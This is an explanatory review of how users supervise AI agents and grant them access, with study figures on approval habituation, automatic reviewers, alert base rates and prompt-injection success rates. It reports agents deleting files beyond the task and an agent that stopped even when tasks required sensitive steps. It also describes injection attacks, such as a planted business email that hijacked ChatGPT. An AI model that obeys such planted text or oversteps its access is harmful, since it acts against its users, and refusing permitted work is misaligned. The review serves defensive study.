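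Brigham and colleagues compared a wider range of designs. They used Janus, a system for building and testing ways to manage an agent's permissions, to build six permission assistants and try them in three scenarios. They found that users' decisions could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from AI could reduce the effort of making them. No design was best in every scenario. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which, according to Yan's summary, might not fit later cases.

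Janus used three kinds of automated responder in place of real users. This makes it easy to compare many designs under identical conditions, and the researchers took account of fatigue. But the results depend on how closely the responders resemble people, and Yan's participants behaved in a way that few designers would have predicted.

Software could also learn a user's preferences from past choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that predicts future permission decisions. Its predictions would be only as good as the decisions it learned from, which may include prompts the user approved out of habit.

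### Approving out of habit

People pay less attention to a warning when they see it repeatedly. Researchers described this effect, called habituation, long before AI agents existed. In a 2012 study of Android by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. In a three-week field experiment by Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018), people heeded permission warnings on their phones less over time, although the decline was slower when the warning's appearance kept changing.

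People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Firefox users continued past only about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a site's encryption. The warnings differed in design, but people had also presumably learned that many encryption warnings came from harmless mistakes by website owners.

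Like the encryption warnings, approval prompts for agents are frequent and nearly always harmless. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 in 100 proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task, so they are clearly willing to disagree when the question seems worth their time.

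Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that users become habituated to agents' approval prompts.

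The experiment has weaknesses. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured, and the files weren't their own, so they had little to lose by clicking through the prompts. People who answered more than 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, such as by working faster. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing manual approval with its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the decline is large, and it fits what Vance and colleagues saw on phones.

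In this experiment, testers added almost nothing to the automatic reviewer. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it would have allowed. Using both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

Anthropic commissioned a separate test of prompt injection from the security company Trajectory Labs. With automatic review on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the equivalent setting in Codex. Without a reviewer, the success rates were 0.09% against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. The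 test involved no human approvers, so it didn't measure how well people would have stopped the same attacks.

Many users have given up on reviewing approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and 43% had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. These users are mostly programmers, who see far more prompts than somebody using an agent to book a restaurant. It is unclear whether ordinary users would go as far, since no vendor seems to have published comparable figures for browser agents.

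### Damage that approval did not prevent

Zhong and colleagues examined what happens when review fails. They collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from sites where programmers report bugs. The agent had done confirmed harm in 158 of the reports. Another 49 described a demonstrated attack, and the remaining 83 described a weakness but no demonstrated damage.

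Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often in what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. At least six reports must have involved both problems, since the two numbers add up to 111.

Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection. In most of the others, the agent made a mistake, such as deleting files it was meant to archive. The study is still relevant to hijacks because users would have had to catch both at the same approval prompt. A person who can't tell that a mistaken command will erase a folder won't be able to tell when an attacker is behind the command either.

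The numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because people post about disasters but don't file a report when they refuse a dangerous action. For the same reason, the study can't show that people with prompts switched on suffered less damage. Zhong and colleagues argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is a plausible reading of the reports and fits the figures from Claude Code, but the reports alone can't establish it.

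A user of Cursor, a coding tool, switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. That was reasonable for the one task, but the user left the protection off afterward, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The researchers propose asking users less before an agent acts and showing them more afterwards. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files were altered and accepts or discards the changes, so the user makes one informed decision instead of many unclear ones. In a test of 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from users.

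This works well for documents on a computer, but many of the worst hijacks have effects elsewhere. YoloFS can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall a resignation letter that has been sent or undo the leak of a password. Zhong and colleagues accept this limit for secrets, so their system still asks before an agent reads sensitive files. In the reports that recorded whether recovery was possible, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent.

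### Why most alerts would be false

A product could save the user's attention by interrupting only when it detects a likely attack. How well this works depends heavily on how rare attacks are, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector raises an alert on 99% of hostile pages and on 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million pages, it would produce the following alerts:

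| | Hostile pages | Harmless pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1 in 100. The detector is very accurate by most standards, but harmless pages are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alerts than real ones.

In general, if *p* is the share of pages that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile pages that trigger an alert, and *f* the share of harmless pages that trigger one, the share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Catching every hostile page would add only one real alert per million pages, so reducing false alarms helps much more. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless pages.

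Someone whose agent read 100 pages a day would see about one alert a day and a real one roughly every 100 days. By the time the first real alert came, they would probably have correctly dismissed around a hundred false ones. Real alerts may be even rarer. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on about 1 page in 124,000, and at that rate only about 1 alert in 1,250 would be real. The rate for a given user could be higher or lower, since people don't read a random sample of the web.

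Real systems can do better than the assumed detector. Anthropic's automatic reviewer flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's coding agents. It missed 17% of dangerous actions, in a test with only 52 of them. If 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, roughly 1 in 50 of its flags would be for a dangerous action.

Anthropic avoids passing most of the false alarms on to users. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user for permission. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, so after a false alarm the agent typically tries again without the user having to do anything. But a user may also never hear about a real attack that the reviewer stopped, and so have no reason to reconsider the task or the site.

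These numbers are also relevant to the 303-person experiment, in which none of the interruptive alerts were false. Someone who had already dismissed a hundred alerts would probably pay less attention to the next one.

### Watching the agent live

Users can also watch the agent and stop it when it goes wrong, as several vendors recommend. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* shows what people can catch this way. In the study, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others, with the order varied between participants. The tasks were on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one manipulative design.

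Participants watched recordings of Operator rather than a live session, with its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, let it run to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement. The recordings gave everyone the same agent behaviour and cut out the waiting, but a real user's attention is likely to wander during those waits.

How much supervision helped depended on the design:

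| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised or buried | 20% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the last two rows in particular could easily be chance. Still, the pattern makes sense. Supervisors did well when the result plainly differed from the request, as when the basket held two items instead of one. They did badly when the evidence was in text they had no reason to read, as it often is in a prompt injection.

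Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. One person said of the options the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones". Eight people described switching back and forth between the two panels and often missing actions that went by too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice because the display didn't explain it. A user who has to guess may assume an innocent reason for a strange step, as one participant did by assuming the agent had chosen the cheapest product.

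When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action and then confirmed it. This is more encouraging than the figures from Claude Code, perhaps because a handful of questions in an hour's session gives people little time to fall into the habit of approving without checking. Participants also had nothing else to do, and no one was trying to hijack the agent.

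*‘Here, Let Me Help’* (2026) examined supervision in more realistic conditions, recording how 30 people intervened while a web agent worked through 12 shopping, travel and information tasks on live websites. It treats intervention mainly as a way to help an agent that struggles with a difficult task. Spotting a hijack is a different skill, because a hijacked agent may look competent while it does the wrong thing.

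Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how closely to watch an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combined interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that this depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or busy they were. It also found that they often understood agents mainly through what they could see. Deciding when to watch in this way is fairly sensible for catching mistakes, since the risk of a mistake depends a lot on the task, but the risk of a hijack has less to do with how the task feels. For example, a busy person would probably ask for an out-of-office reply and turn to something else, leaving the agent to open the mailbox unwatched.

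## Which tasks and access people grant

An unwatched agent's access limits the damage it can do. People mostly set that access when they choose a task and connect an account, before any approval prompt appears. The evidence on these choices comes from one large survey and vendors' usage records, and nearly all of it covers what people did, not what they knew.

### Outside content in a connected chatbot

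In June and July 2024, Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They analysed the answers of 906 who used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. They asked whether people gave the chatbot content they had not created themselves, such as a downloaded document, and whether they had connected it to other programs.

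| | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content they had not created | 39% | 35% |
| Connected the chatbot to other programs | 24% | 16% |
| Did both | 12% | 8% |

Giving a chatbot outside text and connecting it to other programs are each fairly safe alone, because a harmful hijack needs both outside text and access to something valuable. Someone who does both may let whoever wrote a downloaded PDF reach the connected program. Grosse and Ebert call this the worst combination, though they note that the file may not be malicious and the chatbot may not be vulnerable.

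The 12% and 8% figures probably understate the problem, because a mailbox already contains strangers' text and a person who connects one has the dangerous combination without uploading anything. At work, 6.3% had connected their email and 8% their calendar, and the figures for leisure use were similar.

People who had connected a program were also more likely to share outside content. At work, 51% of them did, compared with 36% of those who had not connected one. In leisure time the figures were 53% and 32%. Some people probably use chatbots more and so do more of everything, including these two things, which are risky in combination.

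Neither self-rated skill with technology nor concern about security and privacy predicted either habit. The only factor that predicted connecting programs at work was whether people were allowed to use chatbots there. Grosse and Ebert analysed each habit separately, so they did not test what predicts having both. Some of their measures also overlapped, which makes it harder to detect the effect of any one.

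The survey measured behaviour, so it doesn't show whether people knew that a document could contain instructions the chatbot would follow. Some of the 12% may have known and accepted the risk. The missing link with concern isn't good evidence of ignorance, because people who worry about chatbots mostly worry about what the company does with their data, which gives them no particular reason to avoid opening a stranger's PDF with a chatbot that can access their calendar.

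These figures are also self-reports from 2024, when users mostly had to supply outside content themselves. A browser agent fetches that content itself, so the first row of the table would be close to 100% for people who use one today, and their risk depends mostly on the access they grant. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with agent users, so the newer figures come from the companies that sell agents.

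### What people hand to a browser agent

The largest source is *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of Perplexity's browser, Comet. Five of the study's six authors work at Perplexity. The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 users of Comet's agent between July and October 2025 and used a classifier to sort all of their agent requests. They counted only requests in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in a connected application, not ordinary questions.

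Just over a third of the requests (36%) were for productivity, such as editing documents and managing email. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. About 7% involved managing accounts, and changing settings or profiles was among the ten most common tasks. Five sites or types of site accounted for 43% of all requests:

| Where the agent worked | Share of requests | What outsiders can add |
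|---|---|---|
| Google Docs, Sheets, Slides and Forms | 12.0% | Shared files, comments, form answers |
| Email services | 11.2% | Any message |
| LinkedIn | 9.4% | Profiles, posts, messages |
| YouTube | 7.0% | Descriptions, comments |
| Amazon | 3.5% | Reviews, sellers' listings |

All five are familiar, and an outsider can put text on any of them where an agent will read it. The first three are of little use to someone who isn't signed in. Email was the most common place for personal requests, which were 55% of the total, so the out-of-office reply is a fairly typical request.

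People also seem to move towards tasks that need more access as they keep using an agent. Compared with users' first requests, later ones were more often about productivity, learning and careers, and less often about travel and media. Yang and colleagues describe this as a move towards more cognitively demanding work, but tasks like editing a document or completing a job application also need more access than finding a video. The study covers less than four months, though, and Perplexity was promoting Comet to students as the academic year began, which may explain some of the shift.

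The researchers recorded the site each request concerned, but that doesn't establish whether the user was signed in or whose text the agent read. They also left out business customers, requests made in incognito mode, and people who had refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training. They had good privacy reasons for these exclusions, which probably removed many of the most cautious users. The remaining sample leans towards enthusiasts. People who had Comet from its first day made nine times as many agent requests as those who joined when it opened to everyone.

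Comet may not be typical either. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 tools built for agents, concludes that there is still little evidence on which environments agents can access, and that most usage studies cover American platforms. However, OpenAI's study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), is consistent with the Comet data. People now use an agent built for programming to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication.

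Users don't choose all of this access deliberately, because products differ in what they permit by default. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT's agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet ran on its own once started. Perplexity, which makes Comet, has said the browser asks for confirmation before sending emails or making purchases, so the two accounts may concern different versions. People who type the same request into different browsers can grant different powers, and few will have compared the rules first.

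### How far users automate approval

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how users' oversight of an agent changes with experience, although they come from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

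Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That seems right, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Intervening this way is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the reasons people gave for interrupting are less reassuring about hijacks. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Suspicion that somebody else was steering the agent is not among the common reasons listed. This is unsurprising, since hijacks are rare, but it means that people developed the habit of interrupting to deal with other problems.

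Anthropic found that by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off approvals or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The share who had written their own rules for skipping prompts was growing by about one percentage point a week. Automatic review is now the default for most of these users, so later figures will be a weaker measure of what people would have chosen without that default.

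How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Claude judged, from limited context, that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that a person was involved in 73%. About half of the actions were software engineering, where people can often undo a bad change. An agent that spends a ninth of its time in people's email is more likely to do something that can't be undone.

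### Whether manipulated pages put people off

The fine-print study by Chen and colleagues (April 2025) comes closest to testing whether exposure to attacks changes what people will delegate. Its 39 participants read an explanation of what an AI agent does, then rated how willing they would be to let one do each of six web tasks, on a seven-point scale. They then did the tasks themselves, on pages the researchers had manipulated, and rated each task again.

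Participants' willingness to use an agent did not change significantly for any of the six kinds of attack, nor did it differ between them. They were about as willing after a page with a phishing link as after one that only froze. Chen and colleagues conclude that participants had limited awareness of the risks.

Participants may well have known that an agent can be hijacked by what it reads, but the experiment can't show it. They never saw an agent act, hijacked or not, and the researchers didn't tell them how badly the agents had done on the same pages. To revise their ratings, participants would have had to notice the manipulation, recognise it as an attack, and realise that an agent would fall for it too. All but one accepted the malicious privacy policy, so many evidently didn't notice the manipulation. The paper offers this as one possible explanation.

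Even a participant who noticed everything might not have become less willing. Someone who had just struggled with a pushy subscription page could reasonably think that software would resist the pressure better. They would have been right about that trick, since the agents almost never gave in to it. If some people became warier and others keener, the average would stay the same. With only 39 people, the study could also have missed a modest change.

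Participants clicked through the privacy policy, as most people do. At one point the paper treats this as a sign of overtrust in agents' output, but there was no agent output for participants to trust.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for human error. Its table shows that 77% of participants left a pre-selected paid subscription switched on, but the text gives 36%. For the page that used emotional pressure, the two figures are 69% and 67%. The second difference is trivial, but the first affects how good people seem to be at spotting such defaults. If the correct figure is 36%, they did much better than the agents, which kept the subscription in 74% to 100% of cases, but if it is 77%, they did about as badly as the most careful agent.

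The models tested as agents included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the fine print manipulated in 67% and 74% of cases. These results are too old to judge today's agents by.

### What a small risk adds up to

To judge whether people grant too much access, we need a rough idea of how often their agents would be hijacked. Nobody has measured this for real users, but we can illustrate the calculation with assumed numbers. Suppose a person gives an agent 500 tasks a year, each task involves reading 20 pages, 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile pages hijack the agent.

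The agent reads 10,000 pages a year, so it meets one hostile page on average. The expected number of hijacks is

500 × 20 × 1/10,000 × 1% = 0.01,

or a chance of about 1% per year. Among 10,000 such users, there would be about 100 hijacks a year.

The result is only as reliable as its inputs, and the last two are very uncertain. OpenAI measured the success rates in the following table, 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna and 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, using automated attacks. The lower rate of hostile pages is the one Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

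| Hostile pages | Attacks that succeed | Yearly chance for one user | Hijacks among 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 420 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.21% | 0.2% | 21 |
| 1 in 124,000 | 1% | 0.08% | 8 |

Real rates could fall outside this range. They could be lower because ordinary attackers are less skilled than a vendor's testers, or higher because a person with a valuable mailbox may receive hostile messages far more often than hostile pages appear in a random sample of the web.

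The example also assumes that hijacks happen independently, which they wouldn't. Many people use the same few models, so an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to all of those people. Instead of 100 hijacks every year, there might be almost none for several years and then a thousand in a week. The long-run average would be the same, but the quiet years would make people feel safer than they were.

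For the same reason, people can't learn the size of this risk from their own experience. If the yearly chance is 1%, then 99 users in 100 will go a year without a hijack, and about 95 in 100 will go five years. Their experience would be much the same if the chance were 0.01%. But they can learn from hundreds of sessions how often the agent makes mistakes, and the growing trust seen in Anthropic's data presumably reflects that.

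### When granting access is a mistake

The cost of a hijack depends on what the agent can access. Suppose a hijacked agent with no accounts does $30 of damage by recommending a bad product, and one with access to a mailbox and a bank account does $10,000. If the chance of a hijack is 1% per year, the expected annual losses are 30 cents and $100. Plenty of people would pay $100 a year to have someone else deal with their email. But each year one person in a hundred would lose the full $10,000, which is an inconvenience for some people and a disaster for others.

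Granting an agent access can be a good decision. It is an informed one if the person knows that someone else's text can redirect the agent, and that the damage can extend to anything the agent has access to, even if the task itself is harmless. They don't need to know the term "prompt injection" or the probabilities involved, which even an expert could only guess.

Someone might connect their mailbox to an agent to get an out-of-office reply, believing that the worst outcome is a wrong date. If they then learned about the planted email and the resignation letter, they might keep the mailbox connected because their chief executive would just phone them. In that case, being uninformed did them no harm. But if they would disconnect it at once, connecting it was a mistake, even if no attack ever comes.

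By this standard, ignorance probably leads to fewer mistakes than the low level of awareness might suggest. Someone who uses an agent to compare prices and find recipes would change very little if they fully understood the risk. The mistakes are probably concentrated among people who have a lot to lose and gain little from the access, such as someone who leaves a payroll system signed in while the agent plans a holiday. The UK survey didn't cover what was in the connected programs or what people got out of connecting them, so we can't tell how many of the 12% were in that position.

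A user who gives an agent access to their mailbox also exposes other people's messages. If the agent forwards those messages to a stranger, the senders bear some of the harm, though they never agreed to the access. A user weighing up their own $100 has no particular reason to consider that harm.

### Why an employer may refuse what an employee accepts

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner told companies that their heads of security "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (quoted in Alger, 2025). The block was meant to last until companies could manage the risks adequately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, and the title of Gartner's report includes the words "for Now".

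In a company with 300 employees who each face the example's 1% yearly chance of a hijack, the chance of at least one hijack per year is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A security chief who hears that figure may feel obliged to act, but it can mislead because the benefits of access also multiply with the number of employees. If access is worth the risk for each employee, and nothing else changes, it is worth the risk for all 300 together.

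At work, one employee's agent may have access to customer records, shared files and internal systems, so a single hijack can cause far greater losses than that employee could suffer at home. The employee also benefits from the saved time while the company and its customers bear most of the loss, so a choice that is sensible for the employee can be bad for the company. These are better reasons for a company to be strict than the near-certainty of an incident somewhere.

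Prompt injection was only part of Gartner's case. Infosecurity Magazine lists other worries, including agents that reason badly, expensive mistaken purchases, stolen credentials, and employees who have the browser complete their compulsory security training. Models have since become much harder to hijack, which weakens the argument about prompt injection but doesn't stop employees from using the browser to avoid training.

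Critics mostly doubted that a ban would work. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls it futile because the technology has already spread throughout the workplace. This is a fair objection to banning one kind of product, since an employee who can't install Comet may still have an assistant in their office software that reads the same documents. A ban could even leave a company worse off if employees turned to personal accounts that the company can't monitor.

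The UK survey, however, offers a little evidence that an employer's rules may limit access better than employees' own sense of the risk. Only permission to use chatbots at work predicted whether employees connected them to programs; skill and concern did not. The survey can't establish cause, since companies that permit chatbots may also set up the connections.

Companies can also choose something in between. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection to businesses, told Alger that caution was justified but recommended limiting which sites an agent can reach and what data can leave. Gartner also advised risk assessments and strict policies, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Gartner* (2025), a notice that passes on the warning. For a company that wants its staff to have agents, such restrictions keep much of the benefit and don't depend on 300 people each making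 a good decision.

### What caution costs

The standard advice is to stay signed out where possible, which is the first of OpenAI's tips in ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. Google Docs, email and LinkedIn made up about a third of the requests in the Comet study, so a person who never signed in would lose at least that much of what people use a browser agent for.

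Signing in only when necessary is less of a burden. By the example's rough figures, about 160 of 500 tasks a year would need an account. If signing in and out takes a minute each time, that is a little under three hours a year. The accounts are then exposed during a third of the tasks instead of all of them, which cuts the expected loss from $100 to about $33. That saves the user roughly $25 for each hour spent signing in and out. But with the lower estimate of hostile pages, the saving is only about $5, or $2 an hour, and it would be reasonable not to bother.

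This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of the advice, because the tasks that need access to a mailbox are also the ones in which the agent reads strangers' messages. The result would also be very different for someone with more to lose.

Some precautions limit an agent's usefulness much more than others. Hardly anyone needs an agent to have constant access to their bank, so keeping bank logins out of the agent's browser profile causes almost no inconvenience and prevents some of the worst outcomes. Doing the same with email means giving up one of the most popular uses of agents. People are more likely to ignore both precautions if a list of tips presents them as equally important.

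A user who watches an agent for all ten minutes of a ten-minute task saves some effort but no time. It is harder to tell how much approving each action slows people down. Anthropic reports that business users who switched to automatic review completed about 25% more code changes. Those who switched may have been busier to begin with, so manual approval probably slows work less than this suggests.

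It also isn't clear that the extra caution made people safer. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Most of these actions seem to have been the agent's own errors rather than hijacks, and the two groups of users may have differed.

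Caution can make an agent less useful. In the fine-print study, OpenAI's Operator resisted most attacks because it stopped or asked the user whenever it met sensitive information, even when the task clearly required it. It finished between 26% and 51% of its tasks, depending on the attack, while the agent running on GPT-4o finished at least 97%. Chen and colleagues saw this as a basic conflict between usefulness and safety. Some of that conflict has turned out to be a limitation of the models of early 2025, since the best current models resist hijacking far better and also get much more done.

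### Whether informing people changes what they grant

No study appears to have told some users about prompt injection and not others, then compared the access they gave their agents. Chen and colleagues measured willingness to delegate but didn't tell participants about prompt injection. The 303-person experiment measured how dangerous people thought each task was and whether they meant to be more careful in future, but not what access they granted afterwards.

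The indirect evidence tends to suggest that knowing about hijacking has a small effect on the access people grant. In the UK survey, concern about security made no detectable difference to what people connected. Claude Code's users, who are mostly programmers and more likely than most to have heard of prompt injection, have been steadily removing their own safeguards. But general concern is very different from a specific explanation. If people read while connecting their mailbox that a stranger's email could make the agent send messages in their name, that information bears directly on the choice they are making.

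Vendors could find out fairly easily. Perplexity and Anthropic already analyse what people delegate and approve, and companies routinely test two versions of a screen on different users. A vendor could show half of its new users a two-sentence explanation when they connect an email account, then record how many go ahead, how many disconnect it within a month, and which tasks they stop delegating. The tasks matter because fewer connected mailboxes wouldn't necessarily mean better decisions, since some of the people who backed out would have gained more from the access than they risked by granting it.

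## Teaching users, and the case for not relying on them

To run such a test, a vendor would first have to explain prompt injection in two sentences. Most explanations save words by comparing it with something people already know, but people may then apply their habits from that familiar thing, and those habits can be wrong for an agent.

### Scams, databases and gullible assistants

OpenAI calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, which means tricking someone into giving away information or access, and compares it to phishing. The comparison fits in that a hostile person wrote the text, the text works by deception, and attackers will change their methods when the old ones stop working. But it also encourages people to look for signs of fraud in a message they may never see.

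The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects on other grounds, arguing that OpenAI shifts responsibility onto users by treating prompt injection like phishing. It makes sense to train people against phishing because it exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, but prompt injection exploits a flaw in how language models work, which users can't fix.

The flaw is technical, but the attacks have come to look a lot like scams. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers tried on ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, lists chores for the recipient, and mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorization to process employees' details. It worked in half of the tests. A filter would have to recognise a lie without knowing the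 facts, so OpenAI concludes that it should limit what a deceived agent can do. Such limits put no burden on users, but a vendor does burden them when it tells them that prompt injection resembles phishing and leaves them to work out the rest.

OpenAI has also compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, as a threat everyone should understand. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. Willison thinks phones have done much better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

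*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that comparing the two flaws is dangerous. Security professionals tend to make this comparison. In SQL injection, the older flaw, an attacker types a database command into a website field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection in the same way, and tells readers to beware of products that claim to stop it.

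This is the most accurate of the explanations, but it was written for professionals. A layperson who learned only that the problem has no cure might give up on agents or stop taking precautions that help. David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper with real powers that a stranger can trick it into using. In the worst case, a hijack is as bad as giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. Someone about to connect a mailbox can therefore ask what a stranger could do with it, even if they know nothing about databases or language models.

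A more familiar version of the same idea compares the agent to a gullible assistant. OpenAI describes a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers lie, and the employer expects some of the lies to work, so a fixed rule caps the refunds. The comparison puts users in the right role, that of an employer who decides in advance what an assistant may do. But people also expect a stern warning to help, and they expect an assistant who falls for a trick to admit it and do better next time. An agent may be tricked into sending a resignation letter and carry on as if nothing had happened. Willison would lend a trusted friend a signed-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an agent faces none.

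No study appears to have compared what people do after hearing each explanation. For decisions about what an agent can access, comparing the agent to an assistant looks the most promising, as long as people also hear that this assistant may follow instructions in any letter it opens and never mention it.

### What phishing training achieved

A good explanation only helps if it reaches people and changes what they do. Companies have trained staff to spot phishing for years, and *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest controlled trials of such training. In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent its staff one fake phishing email a month for eight months. The analysis covers 19,789 employees.

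The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link in a fake email landed on a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and it gave either general advice or advice about that specific email. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

Across the ten emails in the trial, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%, so the effect is probably real but small. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once.

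The 1.7-point difference measures the whole programme, so it may understate the lesson's effect on people who saw it. Employees saw a training page only after clicking, so by the second email about nine in ten people in the trained groups had not yet seen one. Those who did see one mostly ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them.

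The required annual security course did no better. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who started one and left. Finishing a static page brought no such benefit. If the difference were only that conscientious people finish their training, it should have appeared with both formats, which suggests that the exercises taught something. But few people finished an exercise, and Ho and colleagues can't rule out that those who did were different to begin with.

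An earlier trial by Daniele Lain and others, which Ho and colleagues review, followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm. In a smaller study, Lain's team found that lessons helped no more than emails warning of consequences for failing future tests, so people may gain more from the reminder than from the lesson. Ho and colleagues conclude that an organisation with a limited budget would probably do better to spend it on technical protection, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the right website.

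### Whether the result carries over to agents

Teaching people to detect hijacks is probably harder than teaching them to detect phishing. Phishing lessons point out warning signs in a message, and some of the medical centre's pages marked them in red on the email the person had just clicked on. If only the agent reads the message, the user can't look for these signs. *Are You Sure?* also argues that when people delegate a task, they stop asking "Is this safe?" and start asking "Is this done?" People are wary of an unexpected email, but they asked for the agent's work and they trust the agent.

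The trial is a weaker guide to teaching people about what an agent should be able to access. Phishing training has to work every time a message arrives. People only occasionally decide whether to connect a mailbox, and the vendor knows when, so it could show them a short explanation at that moment. The medical centre's staff had also already been taught about phishing, since even the control group had to take the annual course. Few people seem to know about prompt injection, so a first explanation may well do more than another phishing reminder. These are reasons to try teaching people, though nobody has shown that it works.

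*Are You Sure?* proposes a "security flight simulator", in which people would work with a hijacked agent and learn from their mistakes without real harm. It presents its own experiment as a prototype. The evidence is what participants said afterwards. They said they would be more cautious in future, and their vague worries about privacy gave way to specific ones, such as data leaking between tools.

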